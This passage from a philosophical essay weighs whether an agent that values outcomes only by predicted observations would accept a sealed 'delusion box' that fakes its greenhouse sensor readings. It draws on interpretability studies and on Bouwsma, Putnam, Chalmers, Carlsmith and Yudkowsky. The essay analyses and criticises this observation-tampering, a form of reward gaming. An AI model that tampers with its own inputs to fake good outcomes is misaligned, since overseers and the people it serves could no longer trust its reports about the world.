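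A variant of Othello is a closer parallel to the sealed box. In *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026) removed the flipping, so that every game filled the same checkerboard pattern and a disc's square determined its colour. They edited the network's internal state to change the colour of a disc. In standard Othello, such edits changed the predicted moves roughly as the rules require, but in this variant every edit failed. The simulator has separate variables for square and colour, as the greenhouse model has for the reading and the plants, but a predictor can predict the games without separating them. Brodjian and colleagues add that a larger network would not need to separate them either.

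A network can keep more information when there are more ways it could be tested. In the same paper, networks predicted what an observer would see in a simulated world of two moving discs. In one version, the observer's viewpoint changed, and the network had to settle its internal state before it received the next viewpoint. Edits to the discs' positions worked much better in this version. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 means the prediction fully matches the edited world, one editing method improved from 0.21 to 0.55 and another from −0.07 to 0.42.

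A network may retain a distinction it doesn't use. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, with probability 1, any two different inputs give a standard transformer different internal states at the last token. They found no exceptions in billions of comparisons across six language models. Strictly speaking, a transformer would therefore have different internal states for "repaired, then good" and "sealed, then good".

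The difference can still be very hard to recover. In *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language*, Badger (2026) trained decoders to reconstruct a text from a network's internal state at the last token. The decoders recovered 5.0% of the tokens from a transformer trained to predict the next token, 4.7% from an untrained one and 33.5% from one trained to reproduce its input. A transformer can also look back at earlier tokens, which serve as a record for as long as they remain in its input.

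A predictor that ignores its older observations could miss a leaky box even after the box had leaked. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports that a small transformer trained on a single hidden process almost exactly matched a predictor that uses only the last eight observations. In the greenhouse, one "bad" reading from the leaky box proves that the plants are in bad condition, but after eight "good" readings such a predictor would no longer use that reading. With *e* at 0.001, the chance that its last eight observations include a "bad" reading is about 0.8% at any given time. An ideal predictor would almost certainly discover the leak within 10,000 steps and would keep using that evidence afterwards.

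## Whether an undetectable illusion lacks anything

A predictive valuer would install a delusion box whose illusion could never be detected, and it might be right that it loses nothing by doing so. If no test could distinguish the illusion from reality, any plan would work equally well in both, nobody inside would notice a disappointment, and no evidence could count against the belief that things were fine. Someone who would still give something up for reality needs to explain what they would gain.

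This defence also includes an argument about what words refer to. The description of L as lacking living tomatoes comes from someone who knows what is behind the gauge. If an agent had spent its whole life with the illusion, its word for tomatoes might refer to whatever produced the readings, and the agent might be correct when it said they were doing well. Philosophers developed arguments of this kind against scepticism, the view that people can't know whether there is a world outside their minds.

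### Bouwsma's evil genius

Descartes imagined an evil genius who deceives him about everything he perceives. In "Descartes' Evil Genius" (1949), the American philosopher O. K. Bouwsma gives the genius a victim called Tom. The genius first makes a world entirely of paper, including the flowers on Tom's table and his girlfriend, Milly. Tom detects the illusion because he can tell paper from the real thing.

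The genius then creates a better illusion, in which nothing exists but Tom has all the experiences he would have had otherwise. The flowers now have depth and scent. Tom suspects nothing, so the genius has to whisper doubts to him and eventually tell him the truth. To explain, the genius puts the flowers in front of a mirror. The reflected flowers, which Tom can only see, are a "thin" illusion, and the ones he can also touch and smell are a "thick" one. Real flowers could also be perceived with a sense that only the genius has, which it calls "cerpicio".

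Tom answers that the genius doesn't mean what people mean by "illusion" or "flowers", and tells it, "You must learn the language of those you are to deceive." The genius destroyed whatever it used to perceive with its extra sense, but what people call flowers are still on the table.

*Bouwsma* (2019), a blog post that quotes the essay at length, concludes that sceptics can't state their doubt unless they already know how to tell illusion from reality. People probably do learn the word "illusion" from cases that somebody can expose, such as paper flowers. But a word can apply beyond the cases people learned it from. Someone who learned the word "star" by looking at the night sky can still talk about stars too far away to see.

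Tom's answer also has a weakness, because he hasn't always lived in the illusion. He learned the word "flowers" from real flowers before the genius destroyed them. If he only ever meant things that look, feel and smell a certain way, he can go on using the word, but he can't do the same with Milly's name. If Milly no longer exists, Tom has lost her, even if he never finds out.

### Words learned inside a simulation

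*The Return of the Evil Genius* groups Bouwsma with George Berkeley and Hilary Putnam, who also attacked the coherence of scepticism. In 1981 Putnam considered a brain that has always floated in a vat, with a computer supplying its experiences. He argued that words refer to things the speaker has some causal connection with. The brain has never had any contact with real trees or vats, so its words "tree" and "vat" don't refer to them. If they refer to anything, they refer to the computer processes that cause its experiences of trees and vats. So if the brain thinks "I am a brain in a vat", its thought is false.

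Chalmers (2003), in *The Matrix as Metaphysics*, agrees that such a brain would have mostly true beliefs, but finds Putnam's argument inconclusive. A causal connection isn't always enough for a word to refer. Early chemists used "phlogiston" for a substance they thought burning things gave off, and the word referred to nothing, even though they had plenty of contact with fire. Chalmers also thinks sceptics can restate their doubt in more general terms. Even if someone's word "brain" refers only to brains in their own world, they can still wonder whether their mind gets its inputs from a computer simulation.

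Chalmers considers someone who has spent their whole life connected to a simulation of an entire world, down to the last particle. He argues that being in this situation is equivalent to three claims being true: computation underlies physics, beings outside physical space and time created the physical world, and the person's mind is outside that world but interacts with it. None of these claims implies that there are no tables. Quantum mechanics changed what people thought tables were made of, but it didn't show that tables don't exist. Similarly, the person in the simulation should conclude that tables are made of bits.

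One objection is that a simulation of physical processes is not the same as the processes themselves. Chalmers replies that any computation detailed enough to simulate physics could be what underlies physics. He thinks it doesn't matter why someone built the computer, as long as the computation has the right connection to people's experiences. The philosopher Terry Horgan objects that people are directly acquainted with spatial properties, which nothing in the simulation would have. Chalmers answers in *The Simulation Hypothesis* that physics already suggests space is not as it appears, yet Michael Jordan is still over six feet tall.

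If this is right, someone who had always lived in such a simulation could want tomatoes and have them. But the argument doesn't support predictive valuing, because it depends on what causes the observations. In L, the gauge is connected to a box that always outputs "good". Suppose a detailed simulation of healthy tomatoes replaced this box and determined the readings. Every test would have the same probability as before, so a predictive valuer would have to be indifferent to the change. Chalmers could say that a lifelong inhabitant has tomatoes only after the replacement. He explicitly rejects Berkeley's view that appearance is reality.

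He also thinks that other kinds of simulation would make more of people's beliefs false.

| Situation | Mostly true beliefs | Mostly false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a whole world, for life | Ordinary beliefs | A few about what underlies the world |
| Simulation that someone entered recently | About their past and the world outside | About their present surroundings |
| Simulation created recently, along with its inhabitant's memories | About present surroundings | About the past |
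| Simulation of a small area, extended as needed | About nearby things | About distant things |
| Random experiences that happen to be orderly | Hardly any about the external world | Most of those about the external world |

An observation valuer has to rate the last case as highly as an ordinary life with the same experiences. A predictive valuer doesn't have to, because if the experiences are random, the probability that reaching for a cup will be followed by the feeling of a cup is tiny, however orderly the experiences have been so far. But if the simulators always extended a small area convincingly, a predictive valuer couldn't object that the rest of the world was missing.

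### Entering after a life outside

Nozick's machine belongs in the second row of the table. Chalmers imagines that someone put him into a simulation yesterday, and that inside it he flew to Las Vegas and is now gambling in a casino. His belief that he is in Las Vegas is false, because his idea of Las Vegas comes from the world where he has spent most of his life, and in that world he is in a laboratory in Tucson.

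A user who has forgotten entering the machine still uses words from her life outside. If she thinks her sister came to her party, the thought is about her actual sister, who wasn't there.

After enough decades in the machine, the user's words might come to refer to simulated things, but that wouldn't satisfy the wants she had when she chose to enter. A gardener who wants her tomatoes to live doesn't get her wish by later using the word "tomatoes" for something else. For a similar reason, Dewey's observation-utility agent would not rewrite its utility function.

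The defence's argument about language therefore doesn't apply to the greenhouse either, provided that the gardener has seen tomatoes before. She can say in her own words what L lacks, even if she can never go inside again. The defence then depends on the claim that a difference matters only if some test could reveal it.

The distinction between lifelong and later entry also makes it harder to interpret De Brigard's survey, in which students imagined learning that they had always been in a machine. On Chalmers's view, students who chose to stay weren't necessarily giving up reality for pleasure. If the machine simulated a whole world with other people in it, the world they already knew was real, and leaving would have meant moving to a different one.

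### Whose observations count

Whether two states are predictively equivalent depends on whose tests count. Someone inside the experience machine can't tell their life from an ordinary one, but a technician can look into the tank. Likewise, the deceived businessman's wife knew she was unfaithful. Counting another observer's tests can distinguish states that were equivalent, but it can never make distinguishable states equivalent.

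| Standpoint | How it separates the machine from an ordinary life | What would prevent this |
|---|---|---|
| User who has forgotten entering | It doesn't | |
| Chooser who remembers everything up to the decision | The decision to enter is part of the history | Someone else connecting the chooser during sleep |
| Onlooker | By looking into the tank | Deceiving the onlooker as well |

Someone deciding whether to enter the machine still knows what it does, so the user's standpoint seems the wrong one for that decision. But taking the chooser's standpoint means valuing two histories differently even though they predict the same observations afterward, and a predictive valuer can't do that.

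Counting onlookers' observations is easier to reconcile with the theory. Like Mill's possible sensations, what a neighbour would see inside gives the gardener a reason to refuse the sealed box. But if she could also seal the whole building so that nobody could ever see in, every observer would have the same observations as with a healthy greenhouse sealed in the same way.

She could give both sealed buildings the same low utility and reserve high utility for a healthy greenhouse that people can inspect. This would stop her from sealing the building. But if the building were already sealed and she could still heat it through a pipe, she would have no reason to keep the tomatoes alive. Counting more observers makes an illusion harder to maintain, but it doesn't help once nobody can expose it. The theory of natural latents has a similar gap, since its guarantee also depends on which observables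 someone chooses.

### Being alone in the machine

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that descriptions of the experience machine often leave out what matters most. If a simulated world contained other conscious people, and its users understood their situation, they might not lose much by choosing it. He therefore describes machines whose users are alone and mistaken even about the simulated world. In one, a physicist is thrilled to be discovering the laws of her world, but she receives reports of eclipses that the simulation's physics would never produce, and data from a particle collider that never ran, even in the simulation. In another, a mathematician delights in proofs that are gibberish. The people these users love are like cardboard cut-outs that the machine makes convincing.

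Carlsmith claims it is reasonable to want contact with reality for its own sake. Suppose someone wants to learn the history of Rome and is offered a more entertaining fake history, with a button that will make them believe it. They can refuse just because they want to know what happened in Rome. Carlsmith doesn't argue that everyone should refuse such a machine. A friend of his would happily enter one if the world's problems were solved, and he would be glad for the friend to have the chance.

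A predictive valuer can object to some of these machines. If the physicist could run the simulated collider herself, she would see true results that contradict the false ones. The mathematician's errors are already on the page, and she misses them because the machine interferes with her reasoning. Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, calls such interference "mind control" and treats it as a separate problem from simulation, since it could happen in a simulated or an unsimulated world.

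The cut-outs are a harder case if they behave in every test just as conscious people would but have no experiences. A predictive valuer must value their company as highly as that of real friends. On Chalmers's own account, someone who had lived among such figures all their life would still be wrong to think "I have friends". He argues that "friend", unlike "hair" or "Tucson", means the same inside a simulation as outside, and that having friends requires other minds.

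The philosopher Grace Helton argues that simulators might prefer to build worlds with only one conscious inhabitant, because these could take fewer resources or avoid needless suffering. She thinks life in such a world would be very bad for many people because they would have no knowledge of other minds. Chalmers agrees that it would be bad, but mainly because the other people would have no minds. He imagines someone who believes correctly, but without good grounds, that the people around them are conscious. This person also lacks knowledge, but Chalmers thinks they are only a little worse off than someone who knows, and far better off than someone whose companions have no minds.

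This is strong evidence against predictive valuing, especially since Chalmers is unusually optimistic about simulated lives. How much it matters in practice depends on whether unconscious figures that behave like people are possible. Chalmers doubts that the laws of nature allow an unconscious duplicate of a person, but he is less sure about figures that merely behave like people. If convincing behaviour always requires a mind, testing for the behaviour would also test for a mind, and a predictive valuer would never face the choice. But if Chalmers is right about what makes the imaginary case bad, the predictive valuer would still have the wrong attitude to it.

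### Travellers beyond observation

Some things can't be observed even though no one has hidden them. Yudkowsky's *Belief in the Implied Invisible* (2008) describes a photon sent into the empty space between galaxy clusters. Because the universe's expansion is accelerating, the photon will eventually be unable to affect the sender ever again. Yudkowsky argues that the sender should still believe it exists, because the evidence supports simple physical laws which imply that it does. Its vanishing would require an extra law, and each bit needed to state that law would halve the law's prior probability. Positing extra photons that obey the existing laws does not lower the prior probability in this way.

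He then imagines sending a spaceship to a distant cluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time the travellers have set up a colony, no message from them can ever reach home. Is it worth sending them for the sake of the happy people who will live there?

One commenter on the essay wrote that if he thought the universe ended at the limits of interaction, he would expect the same experiences, so he saw no point in arguing. But whether someone believes the universe continues past those limits can affect what they do, because there would be no altruistic reason to build the ship if it were going to vanish on the way.

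In a later essay, *The Fabric of Real Things* (2012), Yudkowsky argues that claims about the ship are meaningful even though nobody can test them. People at home can refer to the ship because they saw the shipyard that built it. By the same standard, it is meaningful but false to say that particles in the centre of the Sun briefly formed a chocolate cake on March 22, 2003.

A predictive valuer can accept all of this and believe that the travellers exist, just as the greenhouse agent knows that the tomatoes in L are dead. But it must assign the same utility to a colony that thrives and one that a faulty reactor destroys on arrival if the difference leaves no trace at home.

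The predictive valuer could reply that people's concern for the travellers depends on what they expect when they make the choice. Engineers can inspect the reactor before launch, so a predictive valuer would expect different observations from a sound ship than from a faulty one, and can prefer to launch the sound one. This probably explains some of the care people take over things they will never see again.

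Valuing outcomes by the observations they predict doesn't account for concern about what happens to travellers once they are out of observable range. Suppose a ship's crew discovers after launch that the reactor has an irreparable fault and will explode on a certain date. A predictive valuer could count an explosion visible from home as a disaster. But if the ship sped up and was out of range by then, and people at home erased every record of the fault, the outcome would predict the same observations as a safe journey. The valuer would pay for the extra fuel even though the travellers would die on the same date either way. Distance has the same effect here as the seal on a removable box.

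A predictive valuer could also count what the colonists themselves observe. A second commenter pointed out that people can't interact with their future selves now, any more than with the colonists. If the valuer cares what its future self would see, it seems arbitrary to ignore what the colonists would see. Counting their observations would let it prefer the thriving colony. But it would then need to care whether there was still anyone on the ship to observe anything. No test at home could reveal that fact about the hidden state, so the valuer would have become a world-state valuer where other minds were concerned.

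A different reply is that people formed the habit of caring about undetectable things in a world where illusions are usually discovered. Suppose a sealed box would save the gardener one unit of effort, but she would lose 50 units if she discovered the deception. She should refuse the box whenever she thinks the chance of discovery is above 2%. Someone who has learned to refuse such boxes might keep refusing even when a philosopher stipulates that discovery is impossible.

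That plausibly explains some people's reluctance to enter the experience machine. The explanation works less well for the travellers, because someone can understand that the expansion of the universe rules out any later news of them and still want them to live. The second commenter described a box that tortures a person for 50 years and then destroys all the evidence, and said he strongly objected to it even though nobody could ever find out. Such concerns may well have begun as a useful habit. A predictive valuer could urge people to give them up, but couldn't claim that people who keep them after reflection already share its values.

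### The value of a simulated life

Chalmers thinks that life in a simulation would be roughly as good as life in an unsimulated world with the same structure and corresponding minds. He allows that the unsimulated world might have some added value, for example because it is natural. Schwitzgebel argues in *Let's Hope We're Not Living in a Simulation* (2024) that people in a simulation would have little reason to assume that it met these conditions. The simulation might contain only one city, or one person in a room for ten minutes. The people in it might never have had a childhood, and many of the people they cared about might not exist.

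Schwitzgebel puts the probability that we are in a simulation at 0.1% to 1%, while Chalmers has put it at 25% or more. They disagree mainly about how likely a simulation is to be small. If simulators ran a million simulations of one person each and one simulation of a billion people, about 99.9% of simulated people would live in the large one. Schwitzgebel accepts this reasoning but replies that large simulations may require too many resources for simulators to run many of them. Chalmers answers that the example already allows for this by assuming a million small simulations for each large one.

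Chalmers also doubts that a city could be simulated without much of the world around it. If he remembers a long video call with someone in California, something must have generated the other half of the conversation, and a crude model of that person would be easy to detect. The same goes for everyone else in the city and everyone they have talked to. Still, he thinks that if we are in a simulation, the probability that it is a small one is at least one in ten, which is enough to make Schwitzgebel's worry reasonable.

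A predictive valuer could share part of this worry. If the simulators are likely to delete the world tomorrow, its inhabitants should think it less likely that they will observe anything after that. But a predictive valuer couldn't object to the absence of distant people if the simulators would always produce convincing evidence of them.

Schwitzgebel has a further objection that applies even to a large, stable simulation. Whoever made it would probably have the power to prevent atrocities and painful diseases, and evidently chose not to. He thinks this makes the world worse, just as it is worse for a child to die from murder or neglect than from an unforeseeable accident. Chalmers replies that the same problem arises for any created world, simulated or not. He isn't sure that an imperfect creator would make things much worse for the inhabitants, who already know how much suffering there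 is and might gain some hope of an afterlife.

If the creators never intervened and left no trace, no test inside the world could reveal whether they existed. A predictive valuer would have to be indifferent to whether suffering came from the creators' cruelty or from blind natural forces. Schwitzgebel thinks the difference matters a great deal. Chalmers doubts that it matters much to the inhabitants, but not because they can't detect it.
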